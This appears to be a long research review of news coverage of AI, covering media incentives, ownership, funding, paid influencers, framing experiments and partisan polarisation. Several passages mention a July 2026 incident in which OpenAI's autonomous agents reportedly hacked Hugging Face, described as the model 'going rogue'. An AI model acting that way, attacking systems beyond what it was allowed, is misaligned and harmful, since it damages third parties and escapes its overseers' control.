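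A story can also be uncritical and alarmist at once. A reporter who repeats an executive's prediction that AI will wipe out millions of jobs, without asking for evidence, gives readers a frightening story led entirely by industry. Charlie Warzel, a writer at The Atlantic, says in Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening* that prominent people in AI have told the public their products would put most people out of work, and that it is a reporter's job to ask about such claims. Warnings from inside the industry appear to be getting more coverage, since Amodei's share of the coverage of AI leaders rose from 4% in 2025 to 17% in early 2026, according to Sanchis's figures.

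### Clicks and bad news

Content analyses describe coverage but can't show why journalists produced it. One possible reason is that bad news attracts readers, and outlets that depend on advertising or subscriptions need readers.

The best evidence comes from Upworthy, an American website known for uplifting stories. It used to write several headlines for the same story and show them to visitors at random, so any difference in clicks must have come from the headline. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 105,000 of these headlines, which had been shown about 370 million times. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%. Only about 15 in every 1,000 views led to a click, so that is roughly one extra click for every 3,000 views.

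Such a gain is worth having for a large website, but it can't explain AI coverage by itself. The experiments ran on one site from 2013 to 2015 and were not about AI. They also measured clicks, whereas a newspaper that depends on subscribers has to keep people reading for months. And *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* found more than three times as many positive headlines as negative ones, the opposite of what we would expect if clicks decided how editors covered AI.

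Conflict may attract an audience better than gloom does. University of Colorado Boulder's *Selling anger* (2025) describes a working paper by three finance professors on six American cable networks between 2012 and 2024. Diego Garcia, one of the three, says the networks prefer talking about the opposing party to talking about their own side's candidates, which was not true 15 or 20 years ago. The paper isn't about AI, but it suggests that cable producers would find AI a more attractive subject once the parties were fighting over it.

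Exciting stories about AI attract readers too. In *AI Hype in Journalism*, Dodds, Mine and colleagues (2026) attribute hype partly to journalists' habits and online platforms' algorithms, and partly to technology leaders' vague promises of a better future. Editors seeking attention could therefore favour stories that present AI as a miracle or a catastrophe over one about a hospital that finds an AI tool moderately useful.

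### Access and announcements

Reporters rely on AI companies for interviews, early looks at new systems and explanations of how they work. They also need news, and AI companies announce something new nearly every week. Marisa Porto, a professor of journalism at the University of North Carolina, told Straight Arrow News that follow-up reporting was missing. She said reporters had often moved on to the next product before anyone could find out whether the last one worked or whether people had adopted it.

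Vicsek and colleagues found that 71% of articles quoting only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion were mainly positive, compared with 12% of articles quoting no such people. University researchers could count as having a stake, since they may be seeking funding for a system they built.

The contrast doesn't prove that the sources changed the tone, because an article's subject can affect both. A reporter who covers the launch of a translation tool will call the company that made it, and one who covers a wrongful arrest caused by facial recognition will call the victim's lawyer. The first article would be more positive than the second, whoever the reporters called.

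Journalists can also add criticism that their sources don't offer. Among New York Times articles that quoted only interested parties, 38% still focused mainly on drawbacks, usually because the reporter supplied the criticism. The share at The Wall Street Journal was 7%. Counting sources therefore doesn't fully measure how critical an outlet's coverage is.

Company leaders are still the most common commentators on AI. In Sanchis's 2026 figures, chief executives and other senior managers made up 55% of commentators, compared with 22% for regulators, 14% for academics, 3% for campaign groups and think tanks, and 1% for trade unions. In her survey of the public, people trusted academics more than chief executives on the subject.

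Companies have the greatest advantage when only they know what happened. In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI system had hacked it, but it did not yet know that the system was OpenAI's. When OpenAI published its account, a critic named Klingebiel objected in Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the company was blaming the model for going rogue instead of admitting it had botched an experiment. Reporters at first had little to check OpenAI's account against. Outside groups published their own reports in late August, more than a month after the attack.

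A reporter who asks awkward questions may also lose access. Pew Research Center's *McClatchy turns to AI after local newspaper layoffs* notes that Chinese officials barred a Bloomberg reporter from diplomatic meetings after she asked Trump about Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia. In that case a government imposed the penalty rather than a company. Such cases rarely become public. The most important effect would be on the questions that reporters decide not to ask, which a content analysis can't count.

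### Shrinking newsrooms

A newspaper with fewer reporters has less time to check what companies tell it. McClatchy, which owns the Miami Herald and The Kansas City Star, cut staff in 2026, then told employees that its business model was no longer sustainable because fewer people were visiting its websites or paying for subscriptions. It plans to rely more on AI tools. Business Insider had laid off a fifth of its staff by the time its chief executive announced in May 2025 that it would go "all-in on AI", according to TheWrap's *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI*. Business Insider later began publishing short news stories written by AI and checked by human editors.

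Slow, expensive reporting is the most likely to disappear. Allaham and colleagues credit investigative journalists with helping to expose two of the best-known failures of automated decision-making: the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and the flaws of COMPAS, an American program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Investigations like these can take months. A local paper can print a developer's job forecast for a new data centre the day it arrives, but checking the forecast against the developer's earlier projects takes much longer.

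Layoffs may make coverage more dependent on announcements, but nobody seems to have compared a newspaper's AI stories before and after it cut staff. The British study from 2018 found heavy dependence on announcements well before the latest cuts, so small newsrooms can't be the only cause. The Danish study found no negative articles in local media. This could be because local reporters lack time for critical reporting, or because local papers like to write about successful local firms.

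Newsrooms that replace staff with software also become customers of the industry they cover. *FAccT-Checked* (2026) reviews scholars who argue that technology companies already controlled much of the distribution and advertising that news depends on, and are now gaining control over the tools for producing it. Some see the companies' grants to journalism as part of the same strategy. In 2023, for instance, OpenAI gave $5 million to the American Journalism Project, which supports local news. The review does not establish that this dependence makes coverage less critical.

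### Licensing deals and lawsuits

AI companies use news articles to train their models and to answer users' questions. Publishers can sell them permission to do this or sue. According to Mint's *AI News Tracker*, CNN, the Financial Times and Axios have joined a programme in which Google pays to use their content, and Google says that more than 400 publications now take part. In 2024 News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, signed a deal with OpenAI that the Journal valued at more than $250 million over five years.

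A publisher that licenses articles to an AI company might hesitate to offend that customer before the contract comes up for renewal. A publisher that is suing an AI company has the opposite incentive, since stories about harm from AI could win public support for its case. The New York Times is in both positions, having sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and also licensed articles to Amazon.

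The Journal has a deal with OpenAI and covers AI more favourably than the Times, but this is more likely because it writes for investors and managers than because of the deal. Vicsek and colleagues found the same difference between the two papers in 2021 and 2022, before the deal or the lawsuit. Any effect of money from AI companies would have to appear as a further change in coverage after the contract was signed, and the content analyses described here were not designed to detect one.

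Licensing payments could also keep newsrooms open and save reporters' jobs, which might lead to more scrutiny of AI companies. Small publishers, which have less to sell and can't afford to sue, will get the least of this money.

### Owners

Some owners of news outlets have large investments in AI. Jeff Bezos, who owns The Washington Post, founded Amazon, one of the world's largest operators of data centres. According to one analysis cited in a Pew Research Center news summary, the Post's opinion section had supported data centres without disclosing Bezos's business interests. Bezos had announced in February 2025 that the section would defend personal liberties and free markets. He may therefore have wanted a section that would favour data centres on principle, but readers still needed to know about his interest to judge the argument.

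Opinion pages are a poor guide to the rest of a newspaper. Bezos had owned the Post for eight years when Vicsek and colleagues began their sample, and the Post was the most critical of the three papers. But owners can influence news as well as opinion. Gilens and Hertzman (2000), in *Corporate Ownership and News Bias*, studied how American newspapers covered a law that let companies own more television stations. Papers whose parent companies stood to gain from the law covered it more favourably than other papers did.

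The strongest evidence that owners influence coverage comes from outlets that changed hands. *Local News and National Politics* (Martin and McCrain, 2019) compared local television stations before and after Sinclair, a conservative broadcaster, bought them. The stations moved to the right and spent more time on national politics, while other stations in the same markets did not change in the same way. This comparison separates the new owner's effect from whatever made the stations attractive to buy.

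### OpenAI buys a talk show

In April 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, a live weekday talk show about technology and business that was popular with founders and investors. OpenAI did not announce the price, but the Financial Times put it in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The hosts, John Coogan and Jordi Hays, had both started companies and were known for friendly interviews with executives, including the heads of OpenAI's competitors.

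OpenAI promised that TBPN would keep its editorial independence, choosing its own guests and running its own programme. But it placed the show in its strategy organisation under Chris Lehane, the veteran political strategist who leads the company's policy work. Critics saw this as contradicting the promise. Editorial independence is hard to rely on when the hosts answer to the person responsible for winning the company's political arguments. He can influence coverage without forbidding anything, because employees usually know what would annoy their boss and may avoid it.

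Defenders of OpenAI's purchase of TBPN usually argue that viewers know who owns the show and can discount what they hear. TBPN was also sympathetic to technology companies before the sale, so there was less scrutiny to lose than if OpenAI had bought a newspaper. Its audience is small but includes many people who fund and run AI companies.

It is unclear whether the purchase changed the show, because there seems to be no published comparison of episodes from before and after April 2026. Researchers could make one using Martin and McCrain's method, by counting how often the hosts discussed failures at OpenAI and at its competitors, with a similar show that kept its owners as a control. The effect might appear first in the guest list rather than in tone, if executives at Google or Anthropic decided not to appear on a competitor's programme. Coverage of the Hugging Face attack in July would be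 a useful test, since an independent technology show would have had good reason to spend hours on it.

### Donors who pay for AI journalism

Some organizations that worry about AI's risks also fund news coverage of it. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit, gives grants to reporters and pays for fellows to work in newsrooms such as Time and NBC News. Its donors have included the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a grant-maker that spends heavily on reducing catastrophic risks from AI.

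Critics object that these donors are buying attention for their own fears. They also note that Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, was an early investor in Anthropic, which might gain from rules that burden its competitors. Tarbell replies that donors have no say in what its fellows write. Editors at the host newsroom assign and edit the stories and can reject them.

Tarbell's arrangement is safer than TBPN's in one respect, because its donors neither own the outlets nor supervise the journalists. An NBC editor who dislikes a fellow's story can drop it without consulting anyone at Tarbell. But the donors can still influence which subjects get covered without ever seeing a draft. Someone who pays for ten more reporters to cover AI will get more stories about AI, and if the selection process favours applicants who take catastrophic risk seriously, more of those stories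 will be about catastrophic risk.

Judging by the available counts, philanthropic money doesn't seem to have taken over AI coverage. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* found that existential risk was a minor theme in the news, and companies still provide most of the commentators. The grants could have had a smaller effect, though, since the theme might have been even rarer without them. To find out, someone would have to compare newsrooms that received fellows with similar newsrooms that applied but received none.

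Time magazine shows how hard it would be to isolate the effect of any one of these incentives. Its owner, Marc Benioff, runs Salesforce, a software company that sells AI products. Time also has a licensing deal with OpenAI and has hosted Tarbell fellows. If its coverage of AI became more or less critical, any of these three ties might be responsible, or the cause might be something else.

### Paid influencers

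Companies and campaigners can bypass editors by paying people with followings on YouTube, TikTok or Instagram. Some of this is ordinary advertising. CNBC reported in 2026 that Google and Microsoft had paid some creators around half a million dollars each to promote their AI products.

Other payments are for political messages. WIRED reported in 2026 that Build American AI, a nonprofit with ties to the super PAC Leading the Future, was paying influencers to praise American AI and warn about China's. The super PAC's backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. On the other side of the debate, the Future of Life Institute has offered funding to creators who make videos about the dangers of AI, and ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligent systems, has sponsored YouTube videos.

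A sponsored creator has a stronger incentive to please the funder than a reporter at a newspaper with a licensing deal does, because the creator is paid directly, often for a message agreed in advance, and has no editor whose job is to object. Creators who already believed the message, though, may only be getting paid to say it more often.

Nobody knows how much of what people see about AI on social media is paid for. Content analyses of the press leave out social media posts, and researchers can count only the paid posts that creators label. American consumer-protection rules require creators to disclose payment when they endorse a product. The rules are much weaker for opinions about public policy, so a viewer is more likely to learn that a company paid for praise of its chatbot than that a political group paid for a warning about China.

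## Does news coverage change what people want done about AI?

Owners, donors and companies pay to influence AI coverage on the assumption that it changes people's minds. Experiments have found that news coverage gets people talking about a subject and teaches them facts, but has much less effect on which policies they support. In one large experiment, messages about AI's effect on jobs increased demand for government action, but the researchers could no longer detect the change about two months later.

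### How coverage could change opinion

Agenda-setting is the effect of news coverage on which issues people and politicians think are important. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw introduced the term in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). During the 1968 presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most, then compared their answers with how prominently the news available to them covered each issue. The issues ranked almost identically in both.

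If people treat heavy coverage as a sign of importance, it can make AI matter more to them without changing which policies they support. A voter who already favours safety audits might start to care about them after a month of front-page stories. But the Chapel Hill study couldn't show whether coverage or voters' concern came first, since editors may also cover what voters already care about.

Framing can change which side people take. In *Framing Theory* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman describe a person's attitude toward a proposal as a weighted sum of her scores for it on each consideration, where the weights are how much each consideration matters to her.

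Suppose Dana is judging a law that requires safety tests for advanced AI. She scores it +4 for safety and −2 for competition with China. If she weights the two equally, her total is +1 and she mildly supports the law. After a week of stories about dangerous AI, she might give safety 80% of the weight, which raises her total to +2.8. After a week of stories about Chinese progress, she might give competition 80% instead. Her total would be −0.8, and she would oppose the law even though her beliefs about its effects hadn't changed.

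If Dana sees both sets of stories, the frames may cancel out and return the weights to where they began. This is one reason an experiment with a single message can exaggerate the effect of news in a country where both sides get coverage. But frames cancel out only if they are similarly strong. In experiments that Chong and Druckman published the same year, a strong frame usually beat a weak one, even when people heard the weak one more often.

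A frame's effect also depends on the audience. In a June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats said it was important for the United States to be the leader in AI, so stories about China catching up would probably influence more Republicans than Democrats.

### Talking, knowing and wanting

*How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (King, Schneer and White, 2017) tested whether news coverage causes public attention. The researchers persuaded 33 mostly small American news outlets to let them set publication dates. In each of 35 experiments between October 2014 and March 2016, two to five outlets wrote articles on a shared subject within a broad policy area, such as immigration, climate or jobs. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks that they expected to be similar, randomly chose one for publication, and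 counted Twitter posts about the policy area in both.

On average, the outlets published about three more articles in the chosen week. Posts about the policy area rose by 19.4% on the first day, and the effect faded to about zero by the sixth. Over the week, the articles produced 13,166 additional posts, which is only 10.4% of a normal week's volume. The figure usually quoted, 62.7%, compares the same week-long total with a normal day's volume.

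This is still a large response to three articles, and it was similar among Republicans and Democrats. The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points toward the articles' views, but the articles may have prompted people who already agreed to speak up rather than persuaded anyone. None of the 11 policy areas was AI, and the researchers chose quiet weeks, when a few articles had less competition.

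A later experiment found that news stories changed what readers believed about the facts but had almost no effect on the policies they wanted. Anand, King and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, worked with Focus Online, a large German news site. They showed volunteers a copy of its homepage with either a true story or a false version that reversed the facts, and corrected the false version afterwards. Of those who read that crime had fallen, 68.5% said that it had, compared with 35.2% of those who read that it had risen. Effects on political attitudes and policy preferences were close to zero, both for crime and in parallel experiments on unemployment, renewable energy and the gender pay gap.

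The result for policy is less decisive than it sounds, because readers saw only one short item and some of the policy questions had little to do with it. After the crime story, for instance, they were asked whether the authorities should be allowed to use facial recognition in public places. Someone could learn that crime was falling and have no reason to change their mind about that. Opinions about AI might also be easier to change than opinions about crime.

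### Do stories about extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics of AI coverage fear that stories about human extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this concern in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people. The experiments took place in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

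Participants saw five headlines and opening lines about either AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group that saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated several possible effects of AI.

Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the first and third studies. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms, and more likely to cause them, than catastrophic ones.

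One contrary result came from the second study, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for testing many hypotheses, this fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and the larger third study found no such drop.

The experiments address only part of the critics' complaint. People who worry about both extinction and bias can rate both risks highly. But space on a newspaper's front page and time in a committee hearing are limited, so discussion of extinction could still displace discussion of bias. The main article also reports how people rated the risks, not which policies they wanted.

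### Jobs, children, the environment and China

In October and November 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues asked 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about policy (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026). Some read a statement by a fictitious politician about automation and AI. The optimistic version promised higher productivity and new jobs, the pessimistic one warned of fewer jobs and worse conditions, and the balanced one combined the two. In the control group, which read nothing, 64% said politicians should intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition on the subject.

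| Statement | Change in share wanting politicians to intervene | Change in share willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No clear change |

The balanced statement is the closest thing to a test of competing frames about AI. It raised demand for intervention by 4 points, when the rise would have been about 2 if people had averaged the optimistic and pessimistic messages. The warning about jobs was probably the stronger frame. The balanced politician also promised both to promote AI and to protect workers, which may have added to the effect by giving readers two kinds of intervention to approve of.

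The statements had more effect on whether people wanted politicians to act than on what they wanted done. All three, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education. Some preferences did differ, with pessimistic readers more likely than optimistic ones to favour taxing robots. But making readers worry about their jobs doesn't reliably lead them to favour a particular remedy.

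Battiston and colleagues conclude that making AI political reduces people's willingness to act. Their results support this for the optimistic and balanced statements but not for the pessimistic one, which most resembles alarming news. Readers may also have been reacting to hearing from a politician at all, since the control group did not. Saying they would sign a petition was also weak evidence that participants would act, as only around 3% went on to sign one.

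The team questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later and found no remaining difference between the groups in demand for intervention or for any specific policy. The smaller sample could have hidden a small lasting effect, and the American election and the fall of the German government had happened in between. Still, people had read the statement carefully, because they had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue. If its effect faded, a single news story that people skim is unlikely to have a longer one. Months of repeated coverage might, but we can't know that from this experiment.

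Researchers have tested other frames, though mostly without checking how long the effects lasted. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) surveyed 2,142 Americans for *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* and found that messages about AI's environmental benefits reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidising AI-enabled technology. In this case the frame affected views on specific policies, perhaps because few people had heard the argument before.

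*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them and existential risk the least. Some of its authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants more public engagement with AI's risks, so they had a practical interest in finding messages that make people act. The result fits with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that catastrophe worried people less than immediate harms did.

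Opponents of strict rules cite competition with China more than any other argument, but it has not turned majorities against regulation in polls. In an April 2026 Change Research survey, most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead (*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, 2026). The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, reports in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) that the same majority preferred binding oversight under every framing in its survey.

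These polls show that support persists after people hear the objection, but they don't measure how much the objection reduces it. Measuring that would require some respondents to answer without hearing about China. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 GovAI report, describes an experiment that did compare randomly chosen groups. Most messages about an AI arms race between the two countries did little to change Americans' preferences. The exception was a warning about the dangers of such a race, which reduced agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27%.

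The preference for safety extends beyond the United States. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries to choose between packages of rules, and people in every country preferred safety to innovation. The countries included China, India, Brazil and South Africa, whose news media differ greatly. People who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulation. Alarming news might therefore increase support for regulation by making AI seem riskier, but people who already want rules may also be quicker to see risks.

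### When the news follows the public

Coverage and opinion can change together because journalists are following the public. Christopher Wlezien and Stuart Soroka argue in *Media Reflect! Policy, the Public, and the News* (2024) that American coverage often reflects changes in government policy and public preferences instead of causing them. A reporter who writes about a new AI law, or about residents protesting a data centre, describes decisions and opinions that already exist. The article may then lead more people to protest, so influence can run in both directions.

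A third factor can also drive both news coverage and public opinion. The release of ChatGPT, for example, could have caused the jumps in both AI coverage and public concern in 2023. To separate these effects, researchers would have to follow news and opinion together over several years, but few study the news at all. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI, of which 12.4% used survey experiments and only 3.2% analysed news media.

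People also learn about AI by using it. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, experience, and innovation*, found that whether Americans had used a chatbot was one of the main factors associated with their concern about AI. Using chatbots could affect concern, or concern could affect use, but experience can at least lead people to reject a message. When the messaging firm Engagious tested the claim that AI is making people dumber, participants who used AI were unconvinced because they didn't think it had happened to them, though they were much more willing to worry about children.

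Living near a data centre should matter too, because noise and electricity bills affect residents regardless of news coverage. No study seems to have compared people who live near data centres with similar people elsewhere to see whether living there changes their views on AI itself.

### The summer of 2026

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 looks like a natural test, because news outlets covered it widely. If alarming coverage makes people want stricter rules, support for regulation should have risen afterwards.

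No pollster appears to have asked the same question about AI rules both just before and just after the attack. The nearest comparisons, from Navigator Research and Ipsos, span many months, and they show demand for regulation growing while fear of losing control of AI barely changed. If coverage of the attack had caused the growing demand, we would expect that fear to have grown too.

Even two identical polls, taken in early July and early September, couldn't isolate the effect of coverage. The whole country could see the news at once, so there was no comparable group without it. People who missed the story probably follow politics less, and would have different opinions anyway. An election campaign was also under way, so any change between the polls could also reflect candidates arguing about data centres and parties signalling positions to their supporters.

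Many people may not have heard about the Hugging Face attack. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which participants used dials to rate messages about AI risk as they heard them. In late July, the firm supported its warnings of catastrophe with quotations from AI company leaders, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For the groups on 13 and 20 August, it replaced the quotations with an account of the attack. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says catastrophe now seemed plausible to people on both sides.

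Focus groups are small, and Engagious did not assign people to the two scripts at random. It also changed other parts of the script, for example by admitting that the risks sounded like science fiction, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much the attack itself persuaded people. It is better evidence that an event can dominate the news for specialists while many other people don't notice it.

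Participants in the July groups had already supported all six policies that Engagious proposed, including safety tests and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The story of the attack could make the danger more believable to such people, but their support for rules had little room to grow. The story might have made them care more about those rules, but a poll that measures only support for regulation would not show that.

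A pollster who had been interviewing people every day that July could have compared answers from just before the news broke with answers from just after, leaving less time for other events to affect the results. The pollster could also have asked people whether they had heard of the attack and how much AI would matter to their vote, to learn whether the story had reached them and made the issue more important to them.

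## Is AI becoming a partisan issue?

AI divides members of Congress by party more sharply than it divides voters. Majorities of both parties' voters want more regulation, and the gap between them had not grown when one polling team repeated its questions in the summer of 2026. Partisan polarisation, a growing gap between supporters of different parties on the same question, is easier to see in Congress and in people's opinions of particular AI companies.

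### Agreement in 2025, mixed signs in 2026

Republicans were once more worried about AI than Democrats. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, broke down Pew's survey results by party. The share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in June 2025, while the Republican share fell from 59% in 2023 to 50% in 2025. Because the two shares were moving in opposite directions, the parties' equal concern in 2025 could have been temporary.

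Democrats and Republicans also held fairly similar views on policy. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025), political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, polled Americans in April 2025 and found that 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans supported strict regulation of AI. They report that party made no significant difference to support once they accounted for age, income, ideology and other characteristics. But ideology overlaps heavily with party, so adjusting for it removes much of what people usually mean by a partisan divide.

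The partisan gap looked wider by September 2026, when about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, according to the AP story in the Los Angeles Times. In YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026), from around the start of June, the shares were 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans. An increase from five points to about 25 in four months would be remarkable, and some of the difference probably comes from the pollsters' methods.

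A better test is to ask the same people the same questions twice. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed about 1,300 adults in February and March and again in June and July, and 1,241 people took part both times. None of the party gaps widened between the two surveys.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the country will be negative | 45%, then 41% | 38%, then 36% | 7 points, then 5 |
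| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 77%, then 80% | 53%, then 58% | 24 points, then 22 |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 57%, then 69% | 39%, then 54% | 18 points, then 15 |

The gaps changed too little to show that the parties were converging. The second survey ended on 19 July, so it can't rule out a split during the last months of the election campaign.

Republicans' and Democrats' views of AI companies have diverged more clearly. In the Axios Harris poll, which ranks well-known companies by reputation, OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Washington Times, 2026). The gap also grew in the same direction for Nvidia, Meta and X. The newspaper says Democrats now have almost no favourable view of such companies, which is hard to reconcile with its report that 35% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans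 had become more positive about AI in the past year. Companies' reputations also reflect more than AI. For example, X belongs to Elon Musk, who spent heavily to elect Trump in 2024.

A Vanderbilt University poll, conducted in February and published in March, seemed to reverse the usual pattern of Democrats favouring AI regulation more than Republicans do. Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* reports that 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favoured regulation. Chance could easily produce that five-point gap, since the margin of error was 3.5 points for all 1,032 respondents, which implies a margin of roughly seven points for the difference between the parties.

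The question's subject may also have increased Republican support. Axios describes the result as support for regulating technology companies, and Daily Record's *VU Unity Poll* calls it support for "technology regulation". Many Republicans have long accused the big technology companies of censoring conservatives, and could want to regulate them without thinking of AI models. In an Annenberg survey from the same weeks, Democrats were 24 points more likely than Republicans to say the government had done too little. That question may exaggerate the divide, because Republicans who like Trump may not want to criticise his government.

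### Fears, rules, politicians and trust

A headline about the "partisan divide" on AI may refer to what voters fear, which rules they want, how their representatives behave or which party they trust. Each of these can change without the others.

Democrats and Republicans differ little in their fears about AI's overall impact, but more in their fears about work. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), 50% of employed Democrats worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, compared with 32% of employed Republicans.

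Most voters in both parties want more rules on AI than there are now, but they disagree about some of the details. When Fox News (2026) asked in May whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI or act independently, six in ten Democrats chose coordination, while six in ten Republicans chose acting independently. An international treaty would therefore probably divide voters much more than domestic safety tests would.

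Members of Congress have split further. In NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, the journalist Anusha Mathur classified 256 members by their public statements and bills. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive about AI and nearly 60% of the Democrats were generally critical, while fewer than 15% in each party took the opposite view. She then asked members whether she had classified them correctly. Democratic offices that disliked the label "critical" sent anxious messages, and she reclassified about a dozen Democrats, many of them as "mixed". Her figures therefore partly measure how members want to appear.

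Newsweek scored every member from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster) in *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) and got a different result from Mathur's. The parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, and far apart only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. The two results may be compatible, because Mathur gave each member a single label and counted support for building AI infrastructure as a positive view. For example, she put Senator Mike Lee in the positive group after he argued for easier permits. Some of the division she found could be about data centres rather than AI itself.

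Members of Congress have not yet split along party lines over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. For *What Washington Says About AGI*, a blogger used language models to score members' statements on the subject. Few members had said anything that took the idea seriously, and those who had were not concentrated on the left or the right. The blogger calls the scores subjective and noisy.

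Neither party has won much trust on AI. About four in ten people told AP-NORC that they trusted neither, and only about half of each party's own supporters thought their party was better equipped to handle it. Navigator Research found that 23% trusted the Democrats more and 25% trusted the Republicans more. In the NBC News poll that The Washington Times covered in March, a third of voters called both parties inadequate on AI policy.

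Trust in government to regulate AI is more partisan than opinion on AI policy, apparently because it depends on who is in power. Anderson and Bishop report that in March 2025, two months into Trump's second term, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Democrats were more likely to trust the European Union to do so, at 54% compared with a third of Republicans. Annenberg also asked whether Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent in 2024, would have done a better job than he had on eight issues. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, but much larger than any gap over AI policy itself.

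### How a new issue acquires sides

Polarisation usually starts among politicians, when they attach a new issue to an old quarrel. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) traces this in state legislatures. A 2019 Idaho bill would have required proof that software used in deciding whom to release before trial was free of bias. Opponents disputed that racial bias was a problem. The Republican sponsor then agreed to focus on opening the software to public inspection, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously.

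By contrast, Colorado's 2021 bill on AI in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote. The debate centred on discrimination, with civil rights and consumer groups testifying on one side and insurers and chambers of commerce on the other. The next year, Colorado restricted facial recognition with some Republican support, after six academics had testified for the bill. Jacobson and colleagues studied only bills that became law, so they would have missed any that failed because of partisan conflict.

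Once politicians have taken sides, journalists report the issue as a contest between them, and voters learn which position goes with which party. Most people don't have time to study the case for safety audits, so they may rely on a party cue, assuming that politicians who share their values have reached a sensible view. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) describes party cues as a mental shortcut that people can follow mechanically, without much regard for accuracy. Even people who know the subject well may follow the cue, because agreeing with their party is part of belonging to it.

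Cues from one party's leaders can turn the other party's supporters against a policy. Suppose the parties are the same size and 60% of each party's supporters favour compulsory audits. Democratic leaders campaign for audits while Republican leaders say nothing. If the campaign wins over 5% of Democrats and turns 15% of Republicans against audits, support rises to 65% among Democrats and falls to 45% among Republicans. This opens a 20-point gap and lowers overall support from 60% to 55%, even though no Republican leader has opposed audits. Republican candidates now have a reason to oppose them, since most of their voters do, and their opposition gives voters a new cue.

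### Climate change and modified food

Something like this seems to have happened with climate change. Republicans and Democrats held similar beliefs about it before countries negotiated the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases. The Breakthrough Institute's *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization* cites Gallup figures showing that the gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who worried "a great deal" about climate change grew from 14 percentage points in 2000 to 49 in 2017.

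*Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) compared nearly 200 opinion polls with news coverage from the same years. Republicans became more sceptical of climate science as Democratic politicians appeared more often in news about it. Merkley and Stecula's Breakthrough Institute article reports that Democrats at times featured in more than half of climate stories, and that at least 90% of their messages supported climate science or action. Republican politicians appeared less often and sent mixed signals, with fewer than a fifth of their messages under George W. Bush casting doubt on the science. Al Gore featured in more than half of Fox News' climate stories in 2007, the year after his documentary came out.

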